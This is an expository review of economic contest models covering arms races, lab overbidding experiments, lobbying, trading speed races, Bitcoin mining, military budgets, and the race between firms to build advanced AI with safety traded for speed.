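| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

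The students flipped far more often when the match was likely to continue. Because one flip was enough to start a conflict, the share of pairs that settled fell from about half to less than a tenth. Students flipped more at higher continuation probabilities in all three sessions, whether those probabilities rose or fell during the session.

The size of the gain mattered much less than theory would suggest. The expected advantage of flipping grows from 15 points to 75 between the last two rows, yet the share of flips hardly changed. It rose clearly, from 51 to 73 percent, only in the session that went from low to high probabilities. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that students who dislike risk may avoid a gamble with an even chance of losing 30 points. Risk aversion cannot explain the 27 percent who flipped when no further round was possible, because flipping then lowered both players' expected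 points. Some of them may have misunderstood the game. Of the 52 students who said they flipped more as the probability rose and explained why, 75 percent behaved at least roughly as predicted, compared with 40 percent of the others.

The experiment shows that many people can see the value of a permanent victory and will gamble on it. It is weaker evidence about whether real rivals would find a way out of an arms race. Each student made one choice per match, which applied to every later round, so nobody could build trust or retaliate. Nobody could choose to disarm either. And in the two lower rows, "conflict" was less wasteful than peace, because flipping gave both players more points on average.

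In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) also found that war became more likely as continued interaction became more likely, but through a different mechanism. In that experiment, arms cost nothing, and one player expected its bargaining strength to change but could not credibly promise not to exploit future strength. Here, unlike in the previous case, war was the inefficient outcome.

*The Costs of Conflict* (2014) questions the assumption that a war destroys the same amount however heavily the sides have armed, and builds on McBride and Skaperdas's experiment to test the case where destruction rises with arms. By the formula above, if each side doubles its arms from 30 to 60 and a war still destroys 30, the threshold for fighting falls from 0.33 to 0.20, so the burden of arms makes war more attractive. If the destruction doubles as well, the threshold stays at 0.33. Cooperation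 is therefore more likely when bigger arsenals do more damage, as they usually do.

### The price of deterrence

In these examples, arms secure a side's share of a settlement. Arms can also keep the peace by making an attack unprofitable, and three political science models start from this purpose.

McBride and Skaperdas credit Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) as the first dynamic model to include such considerations. In Powell's model, each state divides its resources between consumption and arms, and needs enough arms to deter its rival. The states cannot bargain or pay each other, so only deterrence can keep the peace. The more a state cares about the future, the more it gains from eliminating its rival, and the more arms the rival needs to deter it.

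Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) adds a dispute that the states settle according to how heavily each is armed. In the most cooperative peace, each state holds just enough arms to leave its rival indifferent between peace and a surprise attack. Fearon treats spending on these arms as a measure of the cost of having no common government.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* extends this model with a specific contest success function, so that the arms level can be calculated. An attacker with arms z defeats a defender with arms h with probability θz/(θz + h), where θ is again the offence-defence balance. At θ = 0.5, an attacker needs twice the defender's arms for an even chance.

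For example, two states might each have resources of 100 a year and dispute something worth 50 a year, which they share equally in peace. If they fight, the winner gets the whole 50 and, from the next year, the loser's resources, which are worth 50 a year to the winner. The winner never needs arms again. The war costs 50 a year, and the loser gets nothing. With d = 0.9, victory is worth 1,350.

At θ = 0.5, each state has to hold 7.4 in arms to deter a surprise attack. A state that put all its resources into such an attack would win 87 percent of the time, so the attack would be worth 1,176. Peace brings each state 125 a year, minus the 7.4 that goes to arms, and this is also worth 1,176. If either state held less in arms, the other would do better by attacking.

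| Discount factor d | Arms each state needs for peace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 |
| 0.99 | 22.3 |

At d = 0.5, even certain victory would not make up for the losses from war, so the states need no arms. As they become more patient, the rewards of victory grow, and in this example peace still holds but the states must spend more on arms to deter each other.

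Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2009) shows why such a peace may not last. An arms level of 7.4 is enough to deter a rival that might secretly put everything into arms. But a rival that has kept to 7.4 has too few weapons to exploit a small weakness. A state that expected its rival to keep to 7.4 could therefore cut its own arms to about 1 that year without being worth attacking. If both states made the cut, a surprise attack would become profitable again. In equilibria of the kind Jackson and Morelli describe, the states therefore choose their arms at random, and war breaks out when the levels are far enough apart. Patience can change how likely each level of arms is, but there is no single level for it to raise.

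In Fearon's model, bargaining prevents this result. A state that cut its arms to 1 would be safe from attack but would get a smaller share of what is in dispute, so it keeps its arms. Armed peace is more stable in this model because arms both deter attack and secure a better settlement, but a state may keep paying for weapons it does not need for its safety.

### When attack becomes easier

Bressler and colleagues argue that the welfare of states falls as technology makes attack easier, reaches its lowest level somewhere in the middle, and then partly recovers. Scholars of war have generally held that states are worse off when technology favours attack, which on this account is true only up to a point.

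Deterrence explains the falling part. As θ rises, a given defence stops fewer attacks, so each state needs more arms to keep the peace. Eventually no affordable level is enough, and war follows. The table below shows this for d = 0.9 under two sets of assumptions. In the first, the costs of war and the value of the loser's resources are as before. In the second, war costs only 20 a year and the victor gets the full value of the loser's resources. Income is the two states' combined total, averaged over time with later years discounted. It would be 250 without arms or war.

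| Offence-defence balance θ | Costly war, half the loser's resources | Cheap war, all the loser's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace, arms of 0.9 each, income 248 | Peace, arms of 7.9 each, income 234 |
| 0.25 | Peace, arms of 2.6 each, income 245 | Peace, arms of 31 each, income 189 |
| 0.7 | Peace, arms of 20 each, income 210 | War, income 210 |
| 2 | War, income 135 | War, income 210 |
| 50 | War, income 150 | War, income 222 |

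Welfare recovers for several reasons, the simplest being that a decisive war ends the need for arms. In the second column, two states at θ = 0.25 together spend 61 a year on deterrence, and a war that costs 20 a year frees the survivor from that spending.

Another reason is that states arm less when either attack or defence has a large advantage. If θ is the strength of attack relative to defence, an attacker with equal arms wins with probability p = θ/(1 + θ). Each state's best spending is p(1 − p) times the value of victory, as in a fixed-prize contest with m = 1. Spending is highest when attack and defence are equally strong, and falls as either gains the advantage because who strikes first then matters more than who has the larger army.

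This effect is weak when states are patient. Suppose victory is worth 1,350. Until θ passes about 11, spending under the rule would exceed the 100 each state has, so both put everything into the war and welfare does not improve. At θ = 50 they spend only 26 each, but an advantage of that size is extreme, since a defender would need fifty times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

Bressler and colleagues therefore add a third reason, that wars are shorter when attack is strong. They treat a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(1 + θ). A war then takes 11 operations on average at θ = 0.1, two at θ = 1 and 1.1 at θ = 10. If each operation costs the same, easier attack makes war cheaper even for perfectly patient states. But they assume the link between strong attack and short wars, based on earlier literature.

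The paper's strongest claim is that a large shift towards attack can leave states better off than the armed peace it replaces. The claim fails for the values Bressler and colleagues use to illustrate it, which are in the first column of the table. They put the value of victory over all future years, 13.5 times a state's resources, into a formula that requires the yearly value, 1.35. With the correct figure, the two states get about 197 a year under the worst sustainable peace, but no more than 155 even when attack has an overwhelming advantage.

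The second column shows that the claim can hold under other parameter values. When attack is overwhelmingly strong, war is better than armed peace if the two states' yearly spending on deterrence exceeds the yearly cost of war plus the value lost when the loser's resources change hands. That sum is 95 in the first column, where the states never spend more than 53 on deterrence, and 20 in the second, where they can spend up to 97. The result depends on war costing little and little value being lost in conquest.

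### What conquest leaves out

Welfare in this model is the sum of what the states receive. The loser gets nothing, but the victor's gain can outweigh that loss. People in the conquered state may disagree, but their interests count only as far as the victor's valuation reflects them. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that a bad regime can entrench itself more deeply after absorbing its rivals.

They support their argument with the unification of Japan. For more than a century, castles and unreliable armies kept warlords from holding much territory. Siege cannon and permanent professional armies changed that in the late sixteenth century, and a long peace followed under the Tokugawa shoguns. China's Warring States period ended similarly, when the ruler of Qin conquered the other states in nine years after siege engines had made strong walls vulnerable.

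But the Japanese case also shows the limits of a model with only two states. After Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified the country in 1590, he had an army of perhaps a quarter of a million men and no one left to fight at home. In the model, he would disband it. Instead he invaded Korea, starting a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people and possibly millions. Victory over one rival ends the need for arms only if no other rival is within reach and the victor does not look for a new one.

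Napoleon's campaigns are a better fit for the prediction about spending. He invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. For Russia, where distance and poor farmland favoured the defender, he assembled 685,000 men and lost most of them. But his quick victories did not bring the lasting saving that the model relies on, because Prussia and Austria survived to fight him again.

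Leaders also have to know how strong attack is, and they have often overestimated it. Bressler and colleagues list the Austro-Hungarian invasion of Serbia in 1914, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Iraqi invasion of Iran in 1980, all meant to be quick. A state that believes θ is 50 when it is really 2 starts a war expecting it to use few resources, but the war uses them all up. The balance between attack and defence can also change during a war. Attacks on the Western Front failed throughout 1915, but by 1918 new tactics and tanks had made them much more effective.

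If war is costly enough, the upper range of θ no longer matters. In the example with d = 0.9, if war cost the victor more than 70 a year, even a certain victory would not be worth having, so neither state would attack or need arms. Bressler and colleagues think that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position, and that they could remain in it even if AI-enabled weapons favoured attack. They add that the model leaves out accidental war, harm to other countries, and the dangerous years before a new nuclear power can be sure of striking back. A federation would remove the need for arms between its members without a war, but states that trusted each other enough to form one might also have been able to disarm.

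## Do real contests waste as much as the models predict?

The models predict anything from no waste to the loss of nearly everything the rivals could have produced, depending on how many rivals there are, how decisive the contest is and how secure their property is. To check a prediction, researchers need to know what the prize is worth and how much all the rivals spent on it, including those who lost. They rarely have both figures outside the laboratory.

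### Contests in the laboratory

Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on Tullock's contest in 1989. Pairs of subjects bid for an $8 prize with m = 1, for which the model predicts that each bids $2. On average they bid significantly more, and their bids varied widely.

Later experiments also found that subjects spend more than the models predict. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments on contests of this kind between identical players. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by between 10 and 256 percent. The median excess was 72 percent. In several experiments the average subject lost money, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

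The excess grows with the number of players. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Lim and colleagues that compared groups of two, four and nine. The last column below combines their results with the predicted dissipation ratio, (n − 1)/n.

| Players | Predicted dissipation ratio | Excess spending | Actual dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 230% | 2.93 |

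In this experiment, nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize. They wasted four and a half times as much as two players did, although theory predicts less than twice as much.

Simple mistakes explain part of the excess. Subjects who don't understand the game and bid at random will bid half their budget on average, so a larger budget should produce larger bids. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for 120 points, where the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Subjects with a budget of 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 bid 21.0. Random bids would have averaged 30 and 20. The two experiments in the review that found no significant excess also capped bids tightly, one at 24 for a prize of 32 and the other at 20 for a prize of 72.

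Mistakes also reduce expected earnings only slightly in these games. If four players compete for a prize of 100 and three bid the equilibrium amount of 18.75, the fourth can expect a net gain of 6.25 from bidding the same amount and 2.5 from bidding twice as much. A subject who sees only whether they won or lost each round will need many rounds to notice the difference.

But some subjects seem to value winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of the contest for 120 points, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid once more for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent bid something, and those who did tended to have bid more in the earlier rounds too. Some may have been confused or thought that the experimenter expected a bid. If winning brings a satisfaction worth w, rivals behave as though the prize were V + w, so w would have to be 72 percent of the prize to explain an excess of 72 percent. That is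 easy to believe of an $8 prize but much harder to believe of a television licence, unless the pleasure of winning grows with the stakes. Sheremeta leaves open whether it does.

Two other explanations work less well. People tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, which should make them bid too much in large groups but too little in pairs, where the chance of winning is a half. But pairs also overspend. People who dislike risk or losses bid less, so these dislikes can explain why some subjects bid less than others, but not why most spend too much.

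It is unclear how far these results apply to firms and governments. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a paper also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the data from the 30 studies. All of them took place in five Western countries, and the pooled analysis gives every result the same weight because the information needed to weight them properly is missing. After adjusting for differences between countries, the paper found that the excess was about 45 percentage points higher in single-round experiments than in those where subjects played repeatedly against changing opponents. Experience therefore seems to reduce overspending, so companies that lobby every year may overspend less than experimental subjects do.

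Real rivals also spend their own money. Price and Sheremeta found that subjects bid less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter had given it to them. Real rivals can often talk to each other, and in an experiment by Cason and colleagues, two contestants who could communicate usually agreed to bid almost nothing. The laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to the level of waste elsewhere, but they are more useful for judging the direction of effects. Experiments have supported most of the theory's predictions about direction, including that weaker rivals are discouraged.

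### Producing and taking in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 guns-versus-butter experiments with 279 subjects, who played in pairs and shared their joint output according to how much each had put into appropriation. The results were close to the Nash equilibrium, and when subjects departed from it, they usually fought a little less than predicted. The departures were larger between fixed partners, and larger in the sixteenth round than over the whole sequence, which suggests that some pairs slowly learned to cooperate.

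*Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes how the experiment also supported two of the model's more specific predictions. Subjects produced less when the rules made appropriation more effective, and under some rules the poorer member of a pair caught up with the richer one, as in the paradox of power.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, found that subjects spent more on conflict than the model predicts. In their game, two players who both spend nothing on conflict keep everything they have. Otherwise a lottery picks a winner, with chances in proportion to spending, and the winner decides how much of the loser's output to take. Even though peace is possible, the equilibrium is to spend half the budget on conflict. The 76 subjects spent 63 percent on average when they met a new opponent each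 round, which left 37 percent for production instead of the predicted 50.

Spending rose with experience in this experiment, from an average of 52 percent in the first round to about 72 percent in the tenth, when four subjects in five were spending more than half their budget. Spending that much is never the best choice for a player who cares only about the average return, whatever the opponent does. According to Lacomba and colleagues, spending rose because subjects who had spent less than their opponent increased their spending sharply in the next round, while those who had spent more did not cut theirs. Richardson's reaction term describes this behaviour quite well, although these subjects had every opportunity to stop and think.

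The lottery accounts for some of the difference from the earlier study. In two extra treatments, Lacomba and colleagues removed the winner's choice of how much to take. Subjects then spent 69 percent when a lottery gave the winner everything and 58 percent when each player received a share proportional to their spending.

Repeated meetings with the same opponent brought average spending down to 38 percent, but few pairs were close to that average. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful round and spent about 55 percent on conflict. The other 13 were at peace for nearly eight rounds out of ten and spent 6.5 percent. Some of them started peacefully. The rest became peaceful only after one player had spent nothing and left itself open to attack. If the winner of that round took relatively little, peace followed 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if it took a lot. These percentages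 come from only 33 rounds, but they fit the argument that restraint depends on repeated play and on surviving the first betrayal. Players in this experiment could always survive a betrayal, because the loser had a full budget again in the next round.

Duffy and Kim studied larger groups, in which ten subjects chose each round whether to be producers, who divide their time between production and defence, or predators, who only take. Theft was very effective in the version they tested. In equilibrium, 77 percent of the group are predators and the producers spend 77 percent of their time on defence, so output is about 5 percent of what the group could produce. Groups ended up near this equilibrium, though producers often defended themselves too little, which attracted more predators. In a few rounds of one session, everyone chose predation, so output was zero.

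In a second version, an eleventh subject acted as ruler and set the level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. If that level is just above 77 percent, stealing is no longer worthwhile and everyone produces. Groups reached this outcome quickly. In theory it raises output from 5 percent of the maximum to about 23 percent, but more than three quarters of everyone's time still goes into defence. Duffy and Kim assumed that the ruler earns what a producer earns, so the experiment doesn't test what happens under rulers who would rather take from producers.

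### The value of licences and the cost of lobbying

Krueger produced the best-known estimates of waste in an actual economy. She put the rents created by government controls at about 7 percent of India's national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. Both far exceed the early estimates of the harm from monopoly.

However, these figures measure the value of the prize. If an imported machine costs 100 at the dock and sells for 150 at home, the licence to import it is worth 50, regardless of what applicants spent to get it. Krueger infers that spending by assuming free entry, which leads to full dissipation. If instead two equal firms had competed for each licence with m = 1, they would have wasted half its value, or about 3.5 percent of income in India and 7.5 percent in Turkey. If officials had given the licences to relatives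 and nobody else had applied, the direct waste would have been close to zero, although people might still have competed to become officials.

Lobbying presents the opposite difficulty, because records of spending exist but the prize is hard to measure. In the early 2020s, organisations reported spending roughly $4 billion a year on lobbying the US federal government, which itself spent more than $6 trillion a year. Most federal spending goes on pensions, health care and interest, which no single lobbyist can redirect. But if lobbying could influence just 1 percent of it, the prize would be $60 billion and the dissipation ratio about 0.07. Reported lobbying leaves out campaign donations, advertising and advisers who don't register, but even if the true total were five times as high, the ratio would be only about a third. Including what firms hope to gain from regulation and tax law would make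 the prize larger and the ratio lower still.

The economist Alex Dickson and co-authors attribute low spending to diminishing utility, meaning that each further gain is worth less to someone who has already gained a lot. Suppose two equal rivals compete for shares of a prize V, with m = 1. The first unit a rival gains is worth one unit of effort to it, but after a gain of z, the next unit is worth only 1/(1 + z/50). That is a half after a gain of 50 and one eleventh after a gain of 500. Each rival's best effort is the usual V/4 multiplied by the value of the next unit at z = V/2, since each rival gets half the prize.

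| Prize | Value of the last unit gained | Effort of each rival | Dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 22.7 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 24.8 | 0.005 |

A hundredfold increase in the prize only doubles the effort, so a very large prize can attract very little lobbying for its size. This explanation fits individuals better than companies, because the owners of a large firm have no obvious reason to value its second billion less than its first, and the firm pays its lobbyists in the same money that it hopes to win. The result also holds only when there are few rivals. If 100 rivals compete for the prize of 1,000, each expects a share of only 10, which it still values highly, and the dissipation ratio rises from 0.045 to about 0.83.

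Another possibility is that lobbying isn't very effective. Two rivals in Tullock's contest reach a dissipation ratio of 0.07 if m is about 0.13, and a rival that spends twice as much as its opponent then wins only 52 percent of the time. Comparing small prizes with large ones could distinguish the two explanations, because spending rises in proportion to the prize with a low m but levels off with diminishing utility. Some reasons for low spending lie outside both models. For example, a tariff protects every firm in an industry, so each would like the others to pay for the lobbying.

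### Races for speed and for bitcoins

Some financial markets come much closer to the contests in the models. When news moves the price of one asset, offers to trade related assets at the old prices stay open for an instant. Fast traders race to accept these offers before the people who made them can cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it rewards whoever is first, even by a millionth of a second.

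Ordinary market records show only the trades and cancellations that succeeded, so they don't show who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the messages that firms send to the exchange, which include failed attempts. According to NBER's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample contains 2.2 billion messages to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, and a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

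The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races act like a tax of about $5 on every $100,000 traded, and that races in stock markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from a few weeks of trading in London, and markets in other countries may work differently.

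The $5 billion tax is again a prize, mostly a transfer from slower traders to faster ones. The study does not measure the waste, which is what firms spend on cables, microwave links and engineers to be first. The six most active firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all wins and losses, but even six equal firms would dissipate 83 percent of the prize with m = 1, or about $4.2 billion. A race in which a tiny lead wins is also closer to the all-pay auction, where even two firms dissipate the whole prize on average. If the high cost of a fast network keeps other firms out, that cost belongs in the total too. These are predictions from the models, and confirming them would require the firms' accounts.

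Exchanges could also remove the prize by adopting a market design that eliminates latency arbitrage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this would reduce what investors pay for liquidity by 17 percent. Firms would then have no reason to keep paying for tiny speed advantages, so the change would end both the transfer and the waste.

Bitcoin mining fits Tullock's formula even more closely. Miners' computers guess at the answer to a puzzle, and the first to find a valid answer adds the next block of transactions to the shared record and collects a reward. This method of choosing who updates the record is called proof of work, and it amounts to a lottery held about every ten minutes. A miner who makes 1 percent of all guesses wins about 1 percent of the time, so the contest success function is the ratio form with m = 1. Anyone with the hardware and electricity can enter.

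The size of the prize in Bitcoin mining is public. Since April 2024, the winner of each block has received 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. That amounts to about 164,000 new coins a year, which would be worth about $16 billion at a price of $100,000 each. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to keep the rewards coming at the same pace however many guesses miners make, so better chips do not produce more coins. If every miner gets better chips, total spending should stay the same, as it did for the litigants with cheaper research.

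The models predict that many miners with equal costs will together spend nearly the whole prize. Differences in electricity prices reduce the waste. If one of ten miners can make guesses at half the cost of the others, it wins a little over half the time, and the dissipation ratio falls from 0.9 to about 0.7. That miner keeps most of the unspent share of the prize as profit.

This prediction is hard to test because miners do not publish all their costs. Some widely quoted estimates of mining's electricity use start from miners' revenue and assume that a fixed share of it goes on power. Using these estimates to show dissipation assumes the answer, as does using Krueger's figures that way. A proper test would need independent data on the number of machines and what their owners pay for power. Even then, not all the spending would be waste, because the cost of making guesses stops thieves from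 rewriting the record. Whether this protection is wasteful depends on whether a cheaper method would work.

### Military spending

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). That was 2.5 percent of world output. In the basic guns-versus-butter model, two equal rivals with m = 1 each spend 50 percent of their resources on arms.

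The secure share, s, can account for this gap. With two equal rivals and m = 1, the arms share is (1 − s)/2, so spending of 2.5 percent implies s = 0.95, meaning that an attacker could seize only 5 percent of what a country produces. This value of s is only illustrative, because it depends on m and the number of rivals, and nobody has measured s separately. With very many rivals, it would be 0.975.

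Applied to single countries, it soon gives odd results.

| | Military spending as a share of output, 2025 | Secure share that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.7% | 97% |
| World | 2.5% | 95% |
| United States | 3.1% | 94% |
| Russia | 7.5% | 85% |
| Ukraine | 40% | 20% |

The formula gives one of Russia and Ukraine a secure share of 85 percent and the other 20 percent, even though they are fighting each other. It assumes equal rivals, but SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's. SIPRI also counts military aid as the donor's spending, so its figure for Ukraine leaves out part of what Ukraine fights with.

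The version of the model for unequal rivals predicts that both sides will spend the same amount on arms, as long as the poorer side can afford it. In 2025, India spent $92.1 billion and Pakistan $11.9 billion. With s set to match their combined spending of $104 billion, the model predicts $52 billion each, which would be about an eighth of Pakistan's output. Pakistan actually spent 2.9 percent of its output. India also arms against China, which accounts for some of the difference, but hardly for a ratio of almost eight to one.

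A weaker prediction, that the poorer side will devote a larger share of its resources to arms, fits better. In 2025 Pakistan devoted a larger share than India (2.9 percent against 2.3), Greece a larger share than Turkey (3.0 against 1.9), and Ukraine a much larger share than Russia. But three pairs are weak evidence, and fixed costs offer a simpler explanation, since every army has them and they take up a larger share of a small economy.

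The figures also bear on the claim that growth leaves the wasted fraction unchanged. China's military spending rose by 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025 but stayed at about 1.7 percent of output. The ratio form predicts this for a country that grows alongside its rivals, but the share would also stay constant if officials simply tied the military budget to national income. Germany's share rose from 1.1 to 2.3 percent over the same years. In the model, such a rise requires a fall in security or a rise in decisiveness, and the invasion of Ukraine plausibly changed Germans' beliefs about both.

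Military budgets are an imperfect measure of waste. They include some useful work, such as disaster relief, and leave out police, private guards, wartime destruction, and investments people never make for fear of losing them. As the margarine example showed, theory gives no reason to expect these omissions to be small.

### Where waste is high

Easy entry raises waste most reliably, both in theory and in the laboratory. Subjects overspent far more in contests of nine than in contests of two. Outside the laboratory, near-full dissipation is most plausible in Bitcoin mining, which anyone can join. Entry matters less when a tiny lead decides the outcome, as in high-frequency trading, because two or three rivals are then enough to cause heavy waste.

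Waste also depends on whether rivals can keep improving their odds by spending more. Miners can always buy another machine, but a lobbyist who has already met every member of a committee has little left to buy. This limit may matter as much as diminishing utility in keeping lobbying spending low.

Among rivals who produce, the difference between 2.5 percent and 50 percent probably reflects how little an attacker can carry off, but also that states know one another and meet again. In the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues, participants spent two fifths less on conflict when they knew they would face the same opponent again, even though everything the loser produced could be taken. Spending fell only because a third of the pairs made peace.

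A high dissipation ratio can mean a small loss if the prize is small. If trading firms dissipated all of the $5 billion at stake in their races, the waste would still equal less than 0.2% of world military spending.

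## What do the models predict for the race to build advanced AI?

A race to build advanced AI could hurt every developer in it, including those that never come close to winning, whereas a trading firm that loses a race for speed loses only what it spent. This danger is a shared hazard, meaning a risk of disaster that one rival's effort creates and all rivals bear. Effort here includes cutting back on safety work as well as spending more, since either can speed a developer up. A developer that cuts back on safety keeps the whole benefit of going faster, while its rivals bear part of the added risk.

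Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A small example shows how the models work. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or rush. A developer that rushes always beats a careful one, but each one that rushes has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each wins half the time. If both rush, they avoid disaster 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and each then has an even chance of winning. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer loses a further C.

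| A developer's expected return | If the other is careful | If the other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| From being careful | 50 | −0.2C |
| From rushing | 80 − 0.2C | 32 − 0.36C |

If C is 100, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Rushing yields 60 instead of 50 against a careful opponent, and −4 instead of −20 against one that rushes. Both therefore rush, and each expects to lose 4, although each would have gained 50 if both had been careful. In Tullock's contest, a rival that expected a loss would stay out and lose nothing, but here a developer that stays careful while the other rushes loses 20.

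When C is between 150 and 200, rushing is no longer the best response to a careful opponent, so each developer does best to copy the other. When C is above 200, being careful is better whatever the other does. Much of the disagreement about the AI race is about which range C falls in.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, teams choose once how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely in this model. For instance, a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety might put it ahead.

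*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure. In the model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each divides its part between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, and the winning system is more likely to cause a disaster. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

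A simple example shows how this can happen, though its assumptions differ from the paper's. Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first, p, is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability q, which is half the square root of the fraction of its resources it spends on speed. A firm that spends a quarter of its resources on speed has a q of 25 percent, and one that spends everything has a q of 50 percent. The prize V is 100, and a disaster costs every firm a further C = 250.

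If a firm raises its spending on speed by 1 percent, p rises by about p(1 − p) percentage points and q rises by half a percent of its current value. With identical firms, the gain and the loss are equal when

(1 − p)(1 − q)V = q(V + C)/2

| Number of firms | Resources spent on speed | Chance that the winner causes a disaster | Expected value of arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 22 |
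| 3 | 30% | 28% | 3 |
| 4 | 36% | 30% | −5 |
| 10 | 46% | 34% | −19 |

With four firms, the winner expects to gain 70 from the prize and lose 75 from disaster, for a net of −5. If a rival wins at the same risk, a firm still expects to lose 75 but gets no prize. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, although all four would be better off if nobody won. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a disaster affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

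The number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so a limit on computing power could do harm. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, but the argument for this policy depends on the pool being fixed. If new firms bring new investors, keeping them out reduces the pool as well as the number of firms sharing it.

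### When would a firm stop?

The firms in that model choose between speed and safety only once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop. Each firm's technology advances by one unit per unit of time until the firm stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. The risk per unit of time, λ, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

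Suppose a firm's future profits would be worth W if it stopped now, and its rival has already stopped. If it continues for a short time dt, its progress raises those profits by a fraction a × dt, a gain of a × W × dt. The chance of losing W in that time is λ × dt, so the expected loss is λ × W × dt. The firm should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

a ≤ λ

The discount rate does not appear, because it affects the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

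The paper uses illustrative values to show how much rivalry can matter. As a firm's technology advances, the value of the prize grows at a rate of 0.3, while the risk λ starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the prize equally, a is 0.3, and they stop after 1.0 units of technological advance, when λ has also reached 0.3. The chance of a disaster by then is 22 percent.

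Suppose that the firms' shares depend on who is ahead, according to Hirshleifer's difference form with k = 1. For two level firms, the prospect of a larger share adds k/2 to a, which rises to 0.8. Each firm therefore continues until the risk reaches 0.8, at 3.5 units, and the chance of a disaster by then is 78 percent. Neither firm gets ahead, because its rival progresses just as far.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the leading technology beyond this level. At 3.5 units, neither firm would continue even if the other had stopped, so a firm that stops can rely on the other to follow. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a lower limit, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In the example, this is 1.9 units, where the chance of disaster is 44 percent. Several equilibria can exist between the limits, but in the one they calculate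 for these values, both firms continue to 3.5 units.

### Slow news and low trust

If firms are slow to notice when a rival stops, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to create danger. To isolate this effect, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would both stop at once if they could see each other. Disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. With the values they choose, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Even with a lag of 10 units, a firm would stop first, although disaster would probably strike before its rival noticed. A safe future is worth more than eight times as much as continuing to race, so even a small chance of reaching it justifies stopping.

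Quicker detection rules out endless racing, but each firm still wants the other to stop first. The firms may therefore go past the safe level while each waits for the other. When detection is fast, though, they go past it only by an amount roughly proportional to the detection lag.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never be willing to stop, and news of a stop takes 2 units of time to arrive on average. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, endless racing becomes less likely. At 50 percent, for example, two firms that are both willing to stop fail to stop at most about 4 percent of the time.

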